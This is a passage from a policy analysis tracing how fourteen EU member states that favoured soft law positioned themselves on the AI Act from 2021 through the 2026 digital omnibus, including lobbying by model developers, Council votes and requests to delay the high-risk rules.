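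How to regulate general-purpose AI was the main decision the Council put off. Estonia had raised the problem in 2021, when it asked how the law would treat GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Such a model has no single intended purpose, but a customer can use it for a purpose on the high-risk list. The 2022 text extends some high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but only through a later implementing act, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. Member states would keep the final say on how the requirements applied.

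Of everything in the Council text, this most resembles the joint paper's preference for evidence before rules. There was a reasonable case for it, because requirements written for a recruitment tool may make little sense for a model with thousands of uses. But neither the makers of these models nor the companies building on them would know their duties when the law was passed.

### What stayed voluntary

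The Czech Republic made the clearest request for soft law in the 2021 comments, for credit scoring. Banks already had to follow EU rules on assessing borrowers, and a revision under discussion would let consumers demand an explanation and a human review of an automated assessment. The Czech finance ministry therefore considered the high-risk rules redundant and thought codes of conduct for the sector would be enough. Credit scoring was not among the three uses the Council deleted.

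Denmark still wanted the label. Its mandate described voluntary codes of conduct as a possible first step towards a European labelling scheme, "which the government will continue to work for" (in translation). It wanted the codes to be less demanding than the high-risk rules, because otherwise all AI would in practice have to meet the strict standard. Danish business groups hoped that the EU would recognise the D-seal as such a code or spread it to other countries.

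The Council's summary of its changes does not mention a label. The written comments of 2021 stop before the proposal's article on codes of conduct, so they do not show how many of the other signatories still wanted a label. The narrower definition of AI and smaller high-risk class did indirectly leave more room for voluntary measures, because more software had no new requirements to meet. But that gave companies no new reason to adopt a code.

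### The example of recruitment software

Suppose a company sells a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and an employer interviews the top ten. The table compares the company's position under a purely voluntary label, the Commission's proposal and the Council's text.

| | Voluntary label | 2021 proposal | 2022 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to meet AI requirements | Only if the maker applies for the label | Yes, because recruitment is on the high-risk list | Yes, unless the program falls outside the definition or its output is purely accessory |
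| Check before sale | Only to obtain the label | Conformity assessment | Conformity assessment |
| Consequence of ignoring the requirements | None if the maker never applied | Fines | Fines, with lower caps for small firms |

With only a voluntary label, the maker of an AI system could choose not to take part, and a rejected applicant would have to rely on existing laws against discrimination and misuse of data.

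The 2021 proposal would have bound the maker of a program that decides who gets an interview, but it would also have bound many others. Sweden warned that the proposal's broad definition would make every IT system used in recruitment high-risk, and added that AI can also protect applicants from human prejudice. Poland wanted to limit the recruitment entry on the high-risk list to systems that make hiring decisions or directly support them. The interview program would have stayed on the list even with that limit, because it directly supports a hiring decision.

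A program that ranks CVs would almost certainly remain high-risk under the 2022 text too. If it learned its ranking from past hiring decisions, it uses machine learning and so meets the definition of AI. Its maker could argue that the ranking is purely accessory because a recruiter makes the final choice, but this is unconvincing if the recruiter never opens the lower-ranked applications. The argument is stronger for a program that only removes duplicate CVs. Cases in between are harder, such as a ranking that recruiters see but say they ignore.

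### Could the fourteen have refused?

The fourteen had about 233 million of the EU's 447 million inhabitants on 1 January 2020, or 52 per cent, according to Eurostat. Four or more states can block a law if they have more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The group could still have done so without France, with 37 per cent, but not without both France and Spain, which would have left it with 26 per cent.

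Passing a law of their own would have been harder for the fourteen. They needed at least one more state and another 13 per cent of the EU's population. Germany could have supplied both, bringing the total to about 71 per cent, but it wanted more regulation than they did. The European Parliament would also have had to agree.

Nobody forced a binding law on the fourteen as a group, since together they could have held out for soft law if they had all wanted it in place of legislation. Individual sceptics had less power. The Czech Republic, Poland and Sweden, which made some of the most far-reaching objections in 2021, had only 13 per cent of the EU's population between them. Any group of signatories needed France or Spain to block the law, and neither had opposed a horizontal law in its published comments. A small country with doubts could therefore achieve more by improving the text than by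 voting against it alone.

Supporting a general approach is also a smaller commitment than supporting a law, because a government may back it to bargain better with Parliament. The unanimous support of December 2022 is good evidence that all fourteen could accept binding rules for high-risk AI, but weaker evidence that they liked the particular rules in the text.

### Objections that the text did not settle

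*Notat til Folketingets Europaudvalg* summarises the comments Danish organisations made on the Commission's proposal in the spring of 2021. The consumer council Forbrugerrådet Tænk warned that a narrow high-risk class would leave out much of the AI that people meet every day, so that only voluntary guidelines would protect them. This objection applies more strongly to the Council text, which has a narrower definition and an exception for accessory outputs. The consumer council also wanted people to be able to challenge an algorithm's decision directly with the company and have a person review it. A complaint to a market surveillance authority may lead to a fine, but it does not necessarily reverse the decision to refuse someone a loan or an interview.

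The Danish Chamber of Commerce made the opposite objection. It thought existing law already covered many of the problems, or should, and that enforcing it better would be a quicker solution. One of the Commission's examples of AI to ban was a talking doll that encourages children to do dangerous things. The Chamber presumed such a doll was already illegal, whether it used AI or played a recording.

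The Confederation of Danish Industry accepted that AI needed regulation and said that companies had asked for it. It worried about the cost of outside checks on established products and about whether the technical standards for showing compliance would be ready in time. The Council took up one of its suggestions by dropping statistical methods from the definition of AI, but the standards still had to be written.

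## What the signatories did after December 2022

Spain took over the Council presidency in July 2023 and had to agree a final text with the European Parliament. Carme Artigas, who had signed the 2020 paper for Spain, was the Council's negotiator, according to Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023).

Parliament and the Council disagreed about which systems should count as high-risk. The Council's filter depended on how much a system's output mattered to a decision. Parliament wanted makers to assess the risks of their own systems, and an authority to rule whenever a maker claimed that its system fell outside the high-risk class. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* reported that Spain might propose a compromise, with binding rules and clear risk criteria for companies to apply.

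General-purpose AI was harder to settle, and the Council had put off the question in 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2023 Parliament backed obligations for companies that develop general-purpose models. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, this set off a large lobbying campaign.

### France, Germany and Italy propose self-regulation

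In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wrote a non-paper titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. Of the three, only France had signed the 2020 paper. The three governments accepted "comprehensive regulation of AI systems" but wanted no statutory duties for foundation models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and other products. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. Under their proposal, the maker of a recruitment tool would have legal duties, while the developer of the language model inside it would follow a code of conduct.

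Under the code, each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. The card might give the model's size, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report developers that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public.

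There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements without correcting the problem, but only after another impact assessment. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", though it is hard to see what would have made it mandatory before there were sanctions. Developers would have had little to fear except bad publicity, which might have worried those that sold to cautious businesses.

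The 2023 proposal was stricter than the 2020 paper in one respect, because it would have required every developer to publish a card, while the 2020 paper's label was voluntary. But it would also have replaced legal duties that Parliament had already drafted, and it clearly put soft law ahead of legislation, which the 2020 paper had left open. France wanted this for only one class of AI, so the proposal does not show that France had turned against binding rules for high-risk uses.

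Germany's change was more surprising, since in 2020 it had wanted broader rules than the fourteen did. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change largely to lobbying by the German developer Aleph Alpha, which had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. The German position matched the company's request to regulate applications and not models, though the meetings don't prove that the company changed the government's mind.

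Parliament objected that the plan would exempt the most powerful AI and leave all the regulatory burden on smaller companies, according to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2024). The objection was strong because a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model cannot easily find out how the developer trained it. A good model card would have helped, but the firm would have had no legal remedy if the card was poor.

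### Cédric O's change of job

Cédric O, who had signed the 2020 paper for France, was by then working for Mistral AI, a French developer of language models with a direct interest in the outcome. He had left the government in May 2022 and became a co-founder and shareholder of the company in April 2023. He advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary inquiry.

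O argued that Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits" European large language models, as AI Business' *France* reported. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts this with his remark as a minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation".

O told the inquiry under oath in May 2026 that his position had not changed at all. He said the provisions he opposed had only appeared in September 2023, although Parliament had backed its own version in June. But he was drawing a real distinction, because the Commission's 2021 proposal, which he called very balanced, had no special duties for general-purpose models. He objected to rules that depended on the computing power used to train a model, regardless of how the model was used. In 2023, however, he was making this argument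 for Mistral and no longer for France.

### The deal and the votes of 2024

The negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December 2023, after more than 37 hours of talks. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach to general-purpose AI had prevailed. All developers of such AI would have to keep technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish summaries of their training material. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations would also have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The deal kept codes of conduct as a way to help these developers comply with the law.

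The deal also let the maker of a system in a high-risk area apply for an exemption if the system posed no significant risk. This was closer to what the fourteen had wanted in 2020 than the Council's filter was, though the maker had to prove that the risk was not significant. Artigas praised the "extremely delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights, the Council of the EU reported. The deal shows that Spain was willing to accept binding duties that France had opposed. It does not show exactly what Spain wanted, because Artigas was negotiating for all the member states, whose ambassadors had approved a revised mandate a week earlier.

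Belgium, another signatory, took over the presidency in January 2024 and told the other governments to accept the deal unchanged or reject it. According to Bertuzzi, France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and to gather enough opposition to change or defeat the text. France, Germany and Italy together had about 47 per cent of the EU's population, but they needed a fourth state to block the deal. Then Germany decided to support it and Italy chose not to oppose it. The French government was divided. The economy ministry was critical of the deal, while the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry liked the exceptions for the police.

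According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France's two remaining objections were that the copyright disclosure rule was too broad and the computing threshold for systemic risk was too low. On 2 February, France joined a unanimous vote for the text, on conditions that included protecting trade secrets and not overburdening the makers of high-risk AI.

The French economy ministry claimed "we have been heard", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. France had won regular updates of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in the law's preamble. Open Future thought France had backed down. That seems closer to the truth, since neither concession removed a duty.

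Ministers adopted the Act on 21 May 2024. The vote was unanimous, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council officially adopts AI Act* (2024), so none of the fourteen abstained. France welcomed the law in a formal statement but asked for flexible implementation, including updates to how the EU classifies general-purpose models. The only other statement in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) came from Austria, which wanted tighter limits on police use of AI.

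### Denmark implements the Act and asks for a pause

The Danish parliament passed a law to enforce the AI Act on 8 May 2025, before most other member states. The Act's requirements apply directly in every EU country, so the Danish law mainly sets penalties and names the authorities responsible. These are the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the Court Administration. The law took effect on 2 August 2025, the EU's deadline for naming these authorities.

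In the same year, Denmark asked the EU to postpone the rules for high-risk AI if technical standards were not ready. A standard sets out how to meet a legal requirement, and a company that follows an officially published one can presume it complies, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains. Without standards, a company must decide for itself how much testing or documentation is enough. Denmark had already made this point in 2022.

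The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Comments on the upcoming Apply AI Strategy* also asked for a permanently lighter reporting duty. Under the Act, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights counts as a "serious incident", which companies must report. Denmark wanted to delete this rule because those laws already have their own penalties and the reports would distract authorities from graver cases. But a report might be the only way an authority learns of discrimination that the victims cannot prove.

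Denmark proposed a one-year pause for the AI Act's high-risk requirements as part of its plans to simplify the EU's digital laws, according to MLex's *Danish proposals to simplify EU digital rules include AI law requirements delay*. It then held the Council presidency in the second half of 2025, and in a note of 23 September it asked the other member states whether the late standards justified a pause. They were divided, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

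The Czech Republic, Finland and Portugal also supported a pause that autumn, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. The advocacy group CDT warned of a "vicious circle", in which governments that expect a delay put off appointing the authorities that enforce the law. Denmark had appointed its own authorities, so it wasn't using the pause to excuse a delay in doing so.

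### Sweden, Poland and the Czech Republic

The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was the first head of government to call for a pause to the AI Act, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He told the Swedish parliament in June 2025 that it was confusing for the Act to take effect without common standards. In July he wrote to the Commission's president asking for a grace period and for attention to overlaps between laws, as MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025) reported. Sweden had doubted in 2021 that AI needed its own law. Its 2025 complaint was narrower, and common standards would resolve much of it.

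Poland, which held the presidency before Denmark, proposed in June 2025 to "stop the clock" wherever standards were missing (Bertuzzi 2025, *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*). It reportedly also wanted wider exemptions for small and midsize firms and waivers for simple systems, which would have permanently lightened the rules (DLA Piper, *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*). But a Polish deputy minister told MLex that any delay should depend on finishing the tools companies needed to comply.

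Another Polish proposal would have postponed only the penalties for high-risk AI, by six or 12 months, according to MLex's *Delay EU AI Act’s penalty regime by six or 12 months*. This resembles the French, German and Italian idea of starting without sanctions, but Poland's delay had an end date, and the duties would have been in the law from the start.

The Czech Republic asked for the longest delay. At a ministers' meeting in June 2025, it proposed postponing some parts of the Act by another two years, heise online's *AI Regulation* reported. The proposal was still milder than the country's 2021 position on the high-risk rules.

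### The omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025 as part of an "omnibus", a package that changes several laws at once. It wanted the high-risk rules to start six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or 12 months in the case of AI in regulated products. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives the latest start dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

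The table shows what the fourteen governments are on record as wanting. The right-hand column comes from Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*, which summarised governments' written comments in February 2026. "Sensitive data" refers to a proposal to let AI makers process information such as ethnicity or health to check for bias. "Staff training" refers to the duty to make sure employees understand the AI they work with.

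| State | Timing of the high-risk rules | Other parts of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | One-year pause; "original timetable" in 2026 | None reported |
| Belgium | None reported | Keep staff training mainly a company duty |
| Czech Republic | Two-year delay for some parts; August 2028 in 2026 | None reported |
| Finland | Pause; "original timetable" in 2026 | None reported |
| France | Supported the omnibus, which delays them | Abolish a registration duty; keep staff training mainly a company duty |
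| Estonia | None reported | None reported |
| Ireland | None reported | None reported |
| Latvia | None reported | Better security for sensitive data |
| Luxembourg | None reported | A clearer threshold for breaches of fundamental rights |
| Netherlands | None reported | None reported |
| Poland | Pause until standards exist, or later penalties | Clearer limits on sensitive data; move some training duties to governments and the Commission |
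| Portugal | Pause | Consult data protection authorities whenever makers use sensitive data |
| Spain | None reported | Keep staff training mainly a company duty |
| Sweden | Pause or grace period | Accept the Commission's text on sensitive data |

The "original timetable" that Denmark and Finland wanted to keep may be the one in the Commission's proposal, because it would be odd for them to defend the dates in the 2024 Act a few months after supporting a pause. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, published by the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, is the source for France's support.

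Several signatories wanted the omnibus to be stricter than the Commission had proposed. Portugal, Latvia, Luxembourg and Poland asked for more safeguards or clearer limits. Only France explicitly wanted to end registration for systems whose makers conclude that they are not high-risk, although registration helps authorities find makers who have understated the risks of their own products. No government in the table proposed replacing the high-risk rules with voluntary ones.

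Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to ComplexDiscovery. The Council adopted it on 29 June. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that it entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

The final version replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates. Companies can now plan for these dates, but the rules will apply then even if the standards are late again. The omnibus also lightened some duties. AI in machinery will be subject to safety requirements under the machinery law instead of directly to the Act, and the Commission can limit the Act's application where other product laws have similar requirements. The fourteen had asked in 2020 for new rules that did not overlap with old ones.

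Two French senators, Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026), in *Proposition de résolution européenne*, regretted the change for machinery because nobody had assessed whether the other law protected people equally well. Cédric O told the parliamentary inquiry that postponing the high-risk rules was a problem, especially for products used by children, even though the rules would not benefit his new business, which sells educational AI to parents.

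The omnibus left the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, as Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows. It also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to the Council of the EU. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
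| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on sexual deepfakes and abuse material; end of the grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox running |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

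The maker of a program that ranks job applicants therefore has 16 more months to comply than the 2024 Act allowed. Until December 2027, applicants wrongly rejected by the program still have to rely mainly on older laws.
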